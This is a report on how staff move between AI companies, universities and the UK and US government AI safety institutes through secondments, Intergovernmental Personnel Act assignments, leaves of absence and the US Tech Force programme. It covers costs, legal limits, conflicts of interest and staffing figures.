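# Secondments and temporary assignments between AI companies, universities and government AI safety institutes

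## What a secondment is and which institutions exchange people

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise the rest of government on the risks. The two most relevant to this report are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the recently renamed US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both date from November 2023. They need people who understand frontier AI (the most capable current systems), and most of those people work at universities or at the companies that build the systems. Some move into government permanently, while others come for a fixed time under arrangements such as secondments, details, fellowships and leaves of absence. Academics also spend a year or two at AI companies.

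In a secondment, a person works for one organisation while another continues to employ them. The Welsh Government's *Secondment Policy* (2025) uses the standard British vocabulary: the "home" organisation is the permanent employer, the "host" is where the person temporarily works, and the "secondee" is the person who moves. The University of Cambridge uses the same words but also applies "secondment" to moves between its own departments, so the word alone is a poor guide to the terms of an arrangement.

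### Four questions that separate the routes

A company researcher working in a government office could be there under any of half a dozen arrangements. These can differ in who employs the person, who pays, who directs the work, and where the person goes afterwards.

A secondee into the Welsh Government does not join its staff. They keep their home organisation's terms and conditions throughout, and cannot apply for internally advertised jobs or enter the civil-service pension scheme. In a fixed-term appointment, by contrast, the host employs the person until a set date, and there need not be a home employer. The Welsh Government may advertise the same post as open to secondees, fixed-term staff and permanent recruits. The Civil Service Commission regulates UK civil-service hiring, and its *January 2026 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) still puts temporary appointments and secondments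 under separate exceptions to the usual recruitment rules. A secondment counts as an exception even when the department ran an open competition to fill it.

A leave of absence falls between the two. The home employer releases the person from work but keeps their job open for their return, and sometimes lets them keep company shares. The person takes an ordinary but temporary job with the host. A guest researcher has the loosest tie to the host, working in a government laboratory with access to some of its equipment or data but not employed there.

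In Britain, the home organisation usually keeps the secondee on its payroll and bills the host. Civil Service Careers' *GovXchange programme*, guidance for exchanges between central and local government, recommends this arrangement but leaves the amount to negotiation, so the host may reimburse all, some or none of the cost. The amount matters more for an engineer from an AI company than for a council officer on loan to a ministry. A public body that reimburses the full cost is paying a company salary, but if it reimburses nothing, the company is paying someone who may be helping to examine its own products.

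The host mostly directs the work, and under the same guidance its managers should supervise a secondee as they would anyone else on the team. But they have less authority over a secondee than over a fixed-term employee, who answers only to the host. Under the Welsh policy, the home organisation's rules cover leave, grievances and discipline, and the home organisation, the host or the secondee can each end the arrangement on four weeks' notice. On such terms, a company could recall its engineer halfway through a project.

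Return from a secondment is less certain than the definition suggests. The Welsh Government normally holds a post open for at least 12 months when one of its own staff goes out on secondment. Staff who stay away longer may have to look for a new role when they return. Under University of Oxford guidance, staff who go to a company or a college keep their continuity of service and their pension is unaffected, but they only "may be able to return" to their old post. If they do, their salary goes back to its earlier level, which implies that it can rise while they are away. Welsh Government staff, by contrast, may not accept a higher salary or any other benefit from a host. Someone who moves permanently resigns and has to apply again to come back.

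The table applies the four questions to each route between companies, universities and the institutes. It uses two American terms. An IPA assignment, named after the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, is a temporary move between a federal agency and a university, a nonprofit or another eligible body. A detail is an assignment in which the person works for an agency without joining its staff. The entries describe usual practice, and individual agreements vary.

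| Route | Who employs the person | Who pays | Who directs the work | Where the person goes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA assignment to a US agency | Home organisation (on a detail) or the agency (on a temporary appointment) | Either or both, by agreement | Host agency | Back to the university or nonprofit |
| Company employee on leave in the US government | Host agency, while the company keeps the job open | Host agency | Host agency | Back to the company, or elsewhere |
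| UK secondment | Home organisation | Home organisation, usually with reimbursement from the host | Host | Back to the home organisation |
| UK fixed-term appointment | Host | Host | Host | No job waiting, unless the person arranged one |
| Funded fellowship | Fellowship body, university or host, depending on the scheme | Usually an outside funder | Host office | Open |
| Guest researcher or visiting scientist | Home organisation | Usually the home organisation or a grant | Researcher and home organisation, within limits the host sets | Remains with the home organisation |
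| Staff exchange between safety institutes | Home institute | As the two institutes agree | Host institute | Back to the home institute |
| Academic on leave at an AI company | Company, while the university keeps the post open | Company | Company | Back to the university, or resignation |
| Permanent move (for comparison) | New employer | New employer | New employer | No planned return |

### AISI and CAISI

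The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests leading models before and after their release, researches safeguards, and funds research elsewhere. The institute says its budget is £66 million a year and describes its design as "like a startup in the government". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an October 2026 speech that it had over a hundred technical experts, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

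For most of its existence, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government broke up that department in July 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for AISI would pass to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. At the end of November, the footer of AISI's website still listed the institute under the old department.

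AISI's leadership changed in the same months. Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and government adviser who had helped set up AISI, became director in August 2026, with Nate Burnikell, a civil servant, as chief strategy officer. By 30 November, when de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, both were using the title of director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* also reported that the interim director, Adam Beaumont, was returning to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency where he had been chief AI officer. Because he came from another employer and was going back to it, his time at AISI resembled a temporary assignment, whatever its formal terms.

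Jade Leung's case is harder to classify because she holds roles in government and at a university at the same time, with no home and host institution in the ordinary sense. She led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer, a full-time post she gave up at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says that she stays on as vice-chair and as an adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, and that she also takes a part-time visiting fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

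The US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* traces the institute to November 2023 and an executive order by President Biden. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, as MacKenzie noted in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Within two weeks the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards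 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

It does similar work to AISI on a much smaller budget. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and assessments of foreign systems. The page also calls the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent director.

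It is unclear who directs CAISI's work, even for permanent staff. CAISI is formally part of the Commerce Department, but ABC News reported in November 2026, citing two former officials, that under a recent arrangement a White House office was to receive informal reports from CAISI officials. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a story in The Information about a plan to transfer three senior officials. Critics of the closer tie worry about political pressure and about findings being softened to suit the technology industry. Others expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI's chain of command is therefore less settled than an agreement for a temporary assignment there would suggest.

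### Why people move, and what they bring with them

Money is the most obvious reason for temporary routes. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the people AISI wants as "some of the most heavily recruited individuals in their fields". According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the institute has still hired well, though it offers less than the private sector. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote AI across departments (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*, 2026). That October, the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a senior scientist (*Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*).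 These are good salaries by British public standards, but a company can add restricted stock units, which are shares it promises to an employee and hands over in stages across several years. An employee who resigns usually forfeits any shares not yet received.

A temporary move can reduce that loss. A person on secondment keeps the company salary, and a person on leave may keep their shares. The host, the company, an outside funder or the person who moves still has to cover the difference in pay.

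Knowledge is the second reason, and probably the stronger one. Developers never publish much of what an evaluator would like to know about a frontier model, including how they trained it, which safeguards failed in internal tests and what their staff worry about. Companies do share some of this. The AI Security Institute says its collaborations with them bring "privileged access to their development approaches" as well as access to models before release. But it has no legal power to demand either, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how quickly the access can stop. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access resumed.

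Someone who has helped to train such models knows much of that background, and no government can take that knowledge away. This is a real advantage, but it is easy to overrate. People who leave a company generally still owe it a duty of confidence, so they are freer to use their judgement than to repeat what they saw. Their knowledge also goes out of date, because the field changes from month to month and a researcher who left a company two years ago knows how it worked then. This favours a steady flow of short assignments over a few long ones, though short assignments also mean more people with a company job to return to.

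University researchers often lack access to the models they want to study. They can download and examine an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its internal parameters, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. But the leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed. Outside researchers can send those models questions after release, but cannot inspect the parameters or observe the training. Anyone who wants to study a closed model in depth, or before its release, has to work with an organisation that already has access, which in practice means the developer or one of the few bodies it trusts. AISI can also offer computing power on a scale few university departments have, because it has priority access to public machines worth more than £1.5 billion. In return, the institutes get scientists who can design experiments and whose careers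 do not depend on one company's products.

Whatever the reason for a secondment, the outside ties that make a person useful to a safety institute can also bias that person's work. The problem also arises outside AI. In December 2025 the UK Treasury had an "Industry Secondee" working on reform of the Consumer Credit Act, which governs lending to individuals. The Civil Service Commission's *December 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) lists an 18-month approval for that person to stay on. Whoever redrafts such a law needs to know how the industry works, but the industry has a stake in the result. The register names the secondee and the department but not the home organisation, so readers cannot tell from it whose interests might influence the work.

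The difficulty is sharper in frontier AI because there are so few companies. A secondee from one developer may see the unreleased models of its direct competitors. The Welsh policy sensibly requires secondees to leave all their notes and records with the host when they leave, but they will still remember what they saw. A secondee who expects to return also has a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass their employer, and an institute that depends on the employer's goodwill for access has a reason not to press for them. A secondee could equally be too harsh on a rival.

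People other than temporary staff can raise the same concerns. Someone who resigns from a company and sells every share has no financial stake left, but may still share its view of which risks are serious. An academic who needs a company's permission to use its models for their next paper also has a reason to be tactful, even if they have never worked there. Secondees and people on leave differ because their tie is on record, with a named employer and usually an end date, so a host can at least ask about it before the assignment starts.

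## US assignments from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a US federal agency borrow someone from a university or a nonprofit for up to four years. In *Governing by Assignment*, a law article from Stanford, Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024) describe how Congress originally intended the Act to help state and local governments, with federal officials going out to advise mayors and legislators. Congress stopped funding the Act's grants in 1981, but the provisions on temporary assignments survived, and agencies came to use them mainly to bring in outside experts.

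### Who is eligible

Both the employer and the employee have to qualify. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) lists eligible employers as state, local and tribal governments and their associations, accredited American universities and colleges, federally funded research and development centres (such as the national laboratories, which work for the government under long-term agreements), and some nonprofits. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to "governments or universities concerned with public management". A think tank that advises agencies on AI policy should qualify easily, but a nonprofit laboratory that only publishes technical papers on language models would find it harder to show that it meets this test.

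Universities need no certification, but a nonprofit must be certified by the agency that wants the person. The nonprofit submits its articles of incorporation, its bylaws, the tax authority's statement of its nonprofit status and any other evidence that its work qualifies. If the agency refuses, the nonprofit can ask the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, to reconsider. According to OPM's guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, one agency's certification is permanent, and other agencies may rely on it or ask to see the papers again. The Department of Agriculture's list of certified organisations had more than 1,000 names by 2022, according to *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress.

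The Act lets agencies make agreements only with employers in the listed categories, which do not include for-profit companies, though no clause bans them by name. An engineer at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google therefore cannot go to CAISI on an IPA assignment, even if the company offers to pay the whole cost, and has to take a federal job instead, either on leave from the company or after resigning. Foreign universities are also ineligible because the regulations require a "domestic" institution.

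The exclusion depends on a person's current employer, so a professor who consults for an AI company still qualifies. An employee of a nonprofit that represents an industry can also qualify. Cui and colleagues describe an assignee who ran a policy office at the Department of Housing and Urban Development from 2011 to 2014 while she was also deputy director of an industry-focused nonprofit. Her office developed the rules for the bodies that the nonprofit represented, and the department's inspector general called this an "inherent conflict of interest".

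The employee must have held a career position with the home organisation for at least 90 days. Under the regulations as written, someone who left an AI company for a permanent university post in September could therefore start at a federal agency in December. OPM excludes students who work as research or teaching assistants, which rules out many of the people who run experiments in university AI groups.

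### The agreement

Agency managers are supposed to initiate assignments, and OPM tells agencies to put the benefit to the two organisations ahead of the employee's wishes. In practice, the agencies that GAO examined mostly arranged assignments through existing collaborations or professional relationships, and seldom advertised them.

The agency, the home organisation and the employee must all sign a written agreement before the work begins. It sets out the old and new positions, the dates and goals, how costs are divided, who supervises the person and who approves leave. It must also state how the home organisation will use what the employee learns. This requirement could be awkward at a safety institute, where much of what a visitor learns may be confidential. GAO found that agreements usually limited the later use of data, research and intellectual property where these were involved.

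The agreement also specifies whether the assignment is a detail or an appointment. A person on detail stays on the home organisation's payroll, but federal ethics law treats them as agency staff. A person on appointment temporarily becomes a federal employee for nearly all purposes. The agency then pays them on the federal scale and cannot reimburse the home organisation for their salary. The maximum base pay on the main federal scale was $159,950 in 2024, before any supplement for local costs, and agencies normally start an assignee at the bottom of the grade. Few senior computer scientists would find that pay attractive. All the incoming assignments that GAO examined were details.

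An assignment can last two years, and the parties can extend it for two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to the home organisation for at least 12 months before another assignment. Assignments separated by 60 days or less count as continuous. The work can be full-time, part-time or intermittent, so a professor could keep teaching and spend one day a week with an agency.

### What a year costs, and who pays

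The agency may cover all, some or none of the cost of a detail. If a computer science professor earns $200,000 a year and the university spends another $60,000 on pension, health insurance and other benefits, a full-time year costs $260,000 before travel.

| Agreed split | Agency pays | University pays |
|---|---|---|
| Agency reimburses everything | $260,000 | $0 |
| University bears 15 per cent | $221,000 | $39,000 |
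| No reimbursement | $0 | $260,000 |

The professor receives the same salary however much the agency reimburses. With full reimbursement, the university has $260,000 to spend on someone else to teach the courses and supervise the students. With no reimbursement, it has to pay both the professor and the replacement. The choice also matters to an agency as small as CAISI, because fully reimbursing one such professor would take 2.6 per cent of its $10 million annual allocation.

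OPM's principle is that whoever benefits most should pay most. The agencies that GAO studied usually reimbursed all or most of the salary and benefits. The 15 per cent in the table is the share that the Department of Energy aims to have the home organisation pay. Seven of the nine Energy agreements in GAO's sample met that target, which saved the department about $33,000 per agreement. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, asked for 10 per cent. NASA, the space agency, also tried 10 per cent in 2008 but dropped it two years later because most of the universities it worked with had no money set aside for cost sharing. A cost-sharing rule therefore favours rich universities, which may be tolerable in AI research because much of the expertise is at a few of them.

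Some agencies also cap the salary they will reimburse. In 2020 the limit was $181,500 at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, and $219,200 at the Army and the Department of Energy. The professor in the example earns $18,500 more than DARPA's limit. The university could make up the difference, or DARPA could make an exception, as it did in two of the 11 agreements that GAO read. If the professor also earned $40,000 a year from job-related consulting and had to stop for the assignment, OPM would let the agency count that income as academic pay, which would bring the total to $240,000, above the limits at all three agencies.

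Even a fully reimbursed academic can cost the government much less than a contractor. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs buildings and purchasing for other agencies, told Cui and colleagues that it reimbursed $175,000 a year for senior academics and $125,000 for junior ones. That comes to between $62 and $88 an hour, against an average of $239 for contractors on similar evaluation work. The comparison makes academics look somewhat cheaper than they are, since a contractor's rate has to cover the firm's overheads while the university still pays its own, but the gap is still large.

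### Supervision, early endings and return

Each assignee has a supervisor at the agency. For years, it was unclear whether assignees could supervise federal employees. OPM's guidance used to allow this, but its officials privately advised agencies not to let assignees appraise employees' performance. Agencies' practices therefore varied. NASA let assignees assess and reward their subordinates, and DARPA valued being able to put them in charge of staff on large projects. GSA did not let them supervise at all.

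GAO asked OPM to clarify this, and OPM has since changed its guidance. An assignee may now lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but may not rate, discipline or reward federal staff. A visiting professor at a testing centre could therefore run the evaluation of a new model from start to finish, but a permanent official would write the team's annual reviews.

The agency has less formal control over the assignee than over its own employees. None of the four agencies in GAO's study wrote formal performance evaluations for people on detail, though DARPA gave them weekly feedback. If the work goes badly, the agency's main remedy is to end the assignment. Either organisation can do that at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible. The assignment also ends automatically if the home organisation no longer employs the person. A professor who resigned from the university mid-assignment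 to join an AI company would therefore lose the federal post too. The rule also gives the home organisation some power over the assignee, because dismissing them would end their work at the agency.

OPM says the agreement should promise that the assignee can return afterwards to the old job or to one of comparable pay, duties and seniority. It also tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent posts, because the Act is not meant as a way to change careers. Federal employees who go out on assignment must then serve the government for as long as they were away, but the regulations put no matching duty on a professor who comes in. The professor could return to the university and leave for a company the next month, subject to the limits on what former officials may do. Energy officials told GAO that those limits had led some candidates to turn down offers.

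### Four uses of the Act

Cui and colleagues interviewed current and former officials, read the statute and agencies' policies, and assembled a sample of 175 assignees from freedom-of-information requests and news articles. Such a sample over-represents people who attract attention, so it is good evidence of the range of jobs that assignees do but not of how common each job is. They sort the uses of these assignments into four groups.

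The Act was originally meant to help local government, but that use has mostly faded. Between 1984 and 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency made 231 exchanges with state and local governments, sending out its own staff in 205 of them. In the three years to May 2019 it had 18 assignees of any kind. The authors suggest that this use could revive in a field where the federal government builds up expertise that the states lack, such as AI.

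For a safety institute, the most important use of these assignments is staffing, in which assignees do an agency's ordinary work for a year or more. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main example. It wants active scientists to help choose which research to fund, but few of them would give up tenure for a civil-service job. In 1989, NSF had 58 assignees among about 1,200 employees. By 2022, assignees filled 12.3 per cent of its full-time-equivalent posts.

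Headcount limits partly explain this growth. People on detail generally do not count towards an agency's staff ceiling, and when a reporter asked in 1997 about the number of assignees, an NSF deputy director pointed to a ceiling that had not risen with the workload. OPM says that using assignments to get round personnel ceilings is contrary to the spirit of the programme. Cui and colleagues are more forgiving, and quote a Carter-era task force that thought a manager who did this and got better work done deserved praise. Small agencies with growing workloads and fixed headcounts are likely to share the task force's view.

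IPA agreements can also let a new office start work before it has a budget. The whole original staff of the Obama administration's Social and Behavioral Sciences Team, which tested findings from psychology in federal programmes, joined on IPA agreements before Congress had funded the team. Much of the early staff of the health research agency ARPA-H also joined on IPA agreements.

The third use of IPA assignments is to fill senior leadership posts, often while an administration waits for the Senate to confirm its nominee. Pamela Karlan, a law professor, ran the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division for some months in 2021 on an IPA assignment. The chief economist of the department's Antitrust Division was also an assignee.

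Projects are smaller and often part-time. The Internal Revenue Service brings in economists who work on confidential tax data they could not otherwise see and publish research from it. In return, the agency gets analysis it could not easily buy. An AI testing centre could make a similar arrangement, giving researchers access to unreleased models if the developers agreed.

### Legal objections and proposed reforms

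Critics have complained since the 1970s that the Act lets officials hire their friends. An agency can choose an assignee without the open competition that civil-service law normally requires, and can match a university salary well above the federal scale. Some programmes, including the tax authority's, do advertise. Cui and colleagues accept that the Act bypasses normal hiring and see this as its purpose, because normal hiring takes 106 days on average and often fails to produce a specialist.

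A harder objection is that assignees may be barred from "inherently governmental" functions, such as deciding agency policy or choosing who receives a grant, which federal policy reserves for government employees. A person on detail is a federal employee for some purposes but not others, and agencies disagree about whether that status is enough. The Department of Health and Human Services bars people on detail from these functions. Cui and colleagues think the restriction does not apply to any assignees, because assignees are bound by federal ethics law and do not profit from the work as a contractor does. They add that an agency can avoid the dispute by having a permanent official review and approve the assignee's recommendations.

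The Constitution's Appointments Clause limits the use of assignees in senior posts, because it requires "officers" of the United States to be appointed by the President, a court or the head of a department. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court applied a two-part test under which an officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority. Most assignees fail the first part because their position exists only under the agreement. An assignee who takes over an existing senior post might meet both parts. The appointment could then be invalid if someone below the head of the department approved it, as can happen in the many departments that delegate approval of IPA agreements to lower officials. On this reasoning, a professor who designed tests at CAISI would raise little constitutional difficulty, but one who served as its director would come closer to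 being an officer, and it would be sensible for the Commerce Secretary to sign the agreement personally.

Outside influence has drawn the most political attention, especially in a dispute over jobs that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt helped to fund. Federal employees ordinarily may not take a salary from outside the government for their government work. The Act makes an exception for assignees, so a home organisation can lawfully pay the whole salary of someone who helps to make federal policy. Criminal conflict-of-interest statutes still restrict which matters that person may handle.

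The article proposes keeping the Act but tightening it in places. Department heads would approve assignments to senior posts with real authority, while junior ones would stay quick to arrange. Each year OPM would publish the number of assignees and the average split of costs, along with the name, home organisation and pay arrangements of each senior assignee. Interviews for the article found that some agencies believe an assignee who keeps working with the home organisation automatically has a conflict of interest, which in effect rules out part-time assignments. The article suggests that a regulation could state that this belief is wrong, and that GSA could run a service to match academics with agencies that have projects for them.

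The most unusual suggestion is to bring in foreign nationals on unreimbursed details. Annual spending laws stop most agencies from paying employees who are not citizens, with a few exceptions. People on temporary visas earned 37.3 per cent of American research doctorates in science and engineering in 2022, so the ban excludes a large part of the technical workforce. The authors argue that it should not apply to unreimbursed details, because the agency pays no salary, but they knew of no agency that had tried this. At a safety institute, the idea would help only with work that needs no security clearance.

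Cui and colleagues openly advocate for the Act, and they work at a university, the kind of employer it serves. Their strongest argument is that when an agency cannot hire an expert permanently, its realistic choice is often to borrow one or go without. This is persuasive for a data scientist on a one-year project, but less persuasive for senior posts, where an administration could nominate someone and ask the Senate to confirm them.

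### How many people move

GAO studied four large users of the Act: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, GSA and NASA. It collected their figures for fiscal years 2016 to 2020, interviewed officials and read 53 agreements, which it did not choose as a representative sample. The agencies' figures add up as follows.

| Agency | Assignments in, 2016–2020 | Assignments out, 2016–2020 |
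|---|---|---|
| Army | 174 | 1 |
| Navy | 84 | 0 |
| DARPA | 33 | 0 |
| Air Force | 12 | 0 |
| GSA | 92 | 29 |
| Department of Energy | 70 | 1 |
| NASA | 54 | 10 |
| Total | 519 | 41 |

The total for the Department of Defense is a minimum, because the department could not say whether some of its components had any assignees. Even so, assignees made up less than 1 per cent of the civilian workforce at each of the four agencies in every year. NSF was an exception, at 12.3 per cent. Almost all the assignments brought people into the agencies rather than sending agency staff out. Officials said they could not spare their own people for a year or two, particularly when the post would stand empty in the meantime.

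Cui and colleagues write that about fifty per cent of DARPA's staff are rotators under the Act, which is hard to reconcile with GAO's count. GAO found that only 21 assignments began there in the four years to 2020, so no more than about 21 assignees can have been in place at the end of that period. If they made up half the staff, DARPA would have about 42 people, and it is much larger than that. The fifty per cent figure comes from a 2015 report and most likely includes staff on other kinds of temporary contract. GAO's count is the better guide to the number of IPA assignees.

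Nobody has a reliable total of these assignments for the whole government. When GAO compared the agencies' figures with OPM's central personnel database, the Department of Energy had reported 53 incoming assignees between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, and the database showed one. The figures differ because agencies must report appointments to OPM but do not have to report assignees who come on detail, as nearly all do. OPM once required a copy of every agreement but dropped the requirement in the 1990s, when it handed most of the oversight to the agencies.

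GAO recommended that OPM start collecting the numbers. OPM refused, saying that new reporting would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the Act. This is a weak reason, because most of the agencies gave GAO complete figures promptly when it asked, and one annual request would be enough. OPM's *Appendix* on audit recommendations for the 2026 budget year again rejects the proposal and says that the office plans no action. It also says that staff cuts in 2025 delayed other improvements to the database. The regulations in force in June 2026 were still essentially those of 2006.

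### Assignees in AI posts

The best-documented AI assignment is that of Lynne Parker, who worked at the White House under an IPA agreement as national AI director and deputy chief technology officer until 2022. Cui and colleagues credit her with helping to produce the government's 2019 plan for AI research and recommending ways to give more researchers access to computing power and data. Her office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, relied heavily on borrowed staff. It listed 32 IPA assignments between January 2021 and August 2022, more than half of them from organisations other than universities. Cui and colleagues also believe that the first AI director at the Department of Veterans Affairs was an IPA assignee, but they infer this from biographies that describe him as a professor at the same time.

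DARPA brought in a programme manager for AI from a federally funded research centre. DARPA officials told GAO that one result was a major advance in voice recognition, with uses in national security and public communications, but GAO did not test this claim. The Army took on a university researcher to adapt robotic perception and intelligence to military medicine. These assignees directed or carried out research, which is closer to the work of a safety institute than Parker's policy job was.

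CAISI can use the Act like any other part of an executive department. A university researcher could join it on detail and lead a set of model tests while keeping a tenured post, and CAISI could negotiate how much of the salary to pay. Outsiders cannot easily establish how far CAISI has used the Act, because OPM's database would not show someone on detail to CAISI and no public register lists assignees by agency. Most of what is known about individual assignees anywhere in government comes from news reports and freedom-of-information requests, so a count for CAISI would have to come from the agreements that its parent, NIST, must keep.

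## Company employees on leave in the US government

Company employees cannot use IPA assignments, so their main route into a federal agency is the US Tech Force, a hiring programme that OPM launched in December 2025. Most of its recruits are early-career engineers who take temporary government jobs. A smaller group are managers on leave from technology companies, who receive a federal salary but formally remain company employees.

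### From nomination to return

A company that signs up with OPM as a partner may nominate employees. In NOTUS's *Silicon Valley Has Bought Into Trump’s ‘Tech Force’*, an executive at Palantir, which sells data software to the military and other agencies, said any employee could volunteer. Snowflake, another data company, had some candidates in mind but also preferred to let employees volunteer. Most of the companies NOTUS asked would not explain how they would choose.

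The employee takes unpaid leave for one to two years. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) gives the fullest official account of the arrangement. It is the Justice Department opinion that let employees on leave keep shares awarded earlier. The Office of Personnel Management gave the department a model case based on conversations with several companies. In it, an employee of a large technology company starts a 12-month job at a federal agency in January 2026. The company nominates the employee for the programme but does not steer them to a particular agency.

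Some companies would grant the leave under a general policy, while others have a "civic leave" policy for public service. In OPM's example of civic leave, employees with a strong performance record qualify after two years at the company. The company pays for their health insurance for up to 13 months, but suspends its retirement contributions and their participation in the share-purchase plan.

OPM recruits and screens candidates, but the agency that wants a candidate must hire them, pay them and find them work. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, agencies use Schedule A, a hiring authority that lets them skip the formal rating and ranking of applicants. When the program launched, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* gave a pay range of $150,000 to $200,000, while Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce*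 gave $135,000 to $195,000. OPM told the Justice Department that Tech Force employees would be at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the main federal pay scale, and would work on discrete technology projects outside policymaking posts.

The retained shares can be worth as much as the salary. In the model case, the company awarded the employee restricted stock units in December 2024, vesting in equal quarterly instalments over three years. Four of the 12 instalments fall within the year in government. If the whole award were worth $600,000, the employee would receive $200,000 in shares that year, which equals the top of the federal pay range. Vesting depends only on continued employment at the company, so the employee has to take leave rather than resign to keep receiving shares.

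When the term ends, the employee can return to the old job. The programme also accepts nominees who leave their company outright.

### Early-career recruits, company managers and partners

Early-career recruits make up most of the target of about 1,000 people. They apply directly and hold ordinary fixed-term appointments, with no home employer to return to. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025) reported that most would start at GS-13 or GS-14. After two years they can try to stay in government or apply to the partner companies, which have promised to consider them.

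In March 2026 OPM expected to bring in more than 100 managers from over 20 companies to lead and mentor the recruits, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). An OPM spokesperson said these managers were the most likely to rely on the Justice Department's opinion. However, OPM had told the department that Tech Force's target employee was young, relatively inexperienced and probably on a standard pay package. That model case may therefore be a poor guide for an experienced engineering manager, who is likely to have more shares and a more complicated contract.

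OPM named 29 partners at the launch and later added nine more. The first group included most of the large American AI developers (OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Amazon Web Services and Google's public-sector arm), but Anthropic is in neither group. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, also joined at the launch, as did large government suppliers such as Palantir, Oracle and the weapons maker Anduril. The later additions include Scale AI, which supplies training data, and Cognition AI, which makes coding agents.

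Partner companies do not have to send anyone. They can also contribute training, mentoring or talks by their executives. OPM's lists do not show which companies have nominated employees.

### How many people have started

Tech Force attracted far more applicants than agencies could quickly take on. The White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that more than 35,000 people had applied. By mid-April OPM was offering agencies over 700 candidates, but only about ten people had started work by 27 May, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). The number who had started then rose quickly.

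| Date in 2026 | Hired or at work | Managers on leave from companies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | About 200 hired, about 10 of them at work | First due the following week; "15 plus" candidates in the pipeline |
| June | About 60 at work | First one at work, at OPM |
| 17 November | About 500 at work | No separate figure |

The November figure, which OPM director Scott Kupor gave in FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), is half the original goal, but OPM still says it will reach 1,000. Some officials blamed routine government hiring procedures. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said that even if Tech Force brought her 300 people, her personnel office might take a month to process them. Pete Waterman of the General Services Administration wrote in a post that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult. The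 agency temporarily put him on leave after the post.

Agencies have to pay for Tech Force staff themselves, which may be another obstacle. The Institute for Law & AI warned early in 2026 that this could slow the programme. It pointed to the Presidential Management Fellows, an older scheme in which OPM chose finalists and agencies decided whether to hire them. About half the finalists in the scheme's last ten years never got a federal post. Tech Force has still grown faster than its closest predecessors. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists, had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort.

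The route for company managers has produced much less. The only confirmed case is the manager who started at OPM in June, and the programme's head, Kevin Hennecken, would not name that person's company. Others have probably followed, since OPM had more than a dozen candidates in May and planned to match them to agencies next. There is no evidence that the number has come near 100.

Tech Force advertises work on installing AI tools, building applications, modernising data and improving online services. None of the placements that OPM has described is at CAISI or involves testing frontier models, though CAISI could take part because its parent, the Commerce Department, is a participating agency. The Institute for Law & AI argues that OPM should add AI evaluation to the advertised work, partly because such work would attract good applicants who cannot easily get the same experience outside government.

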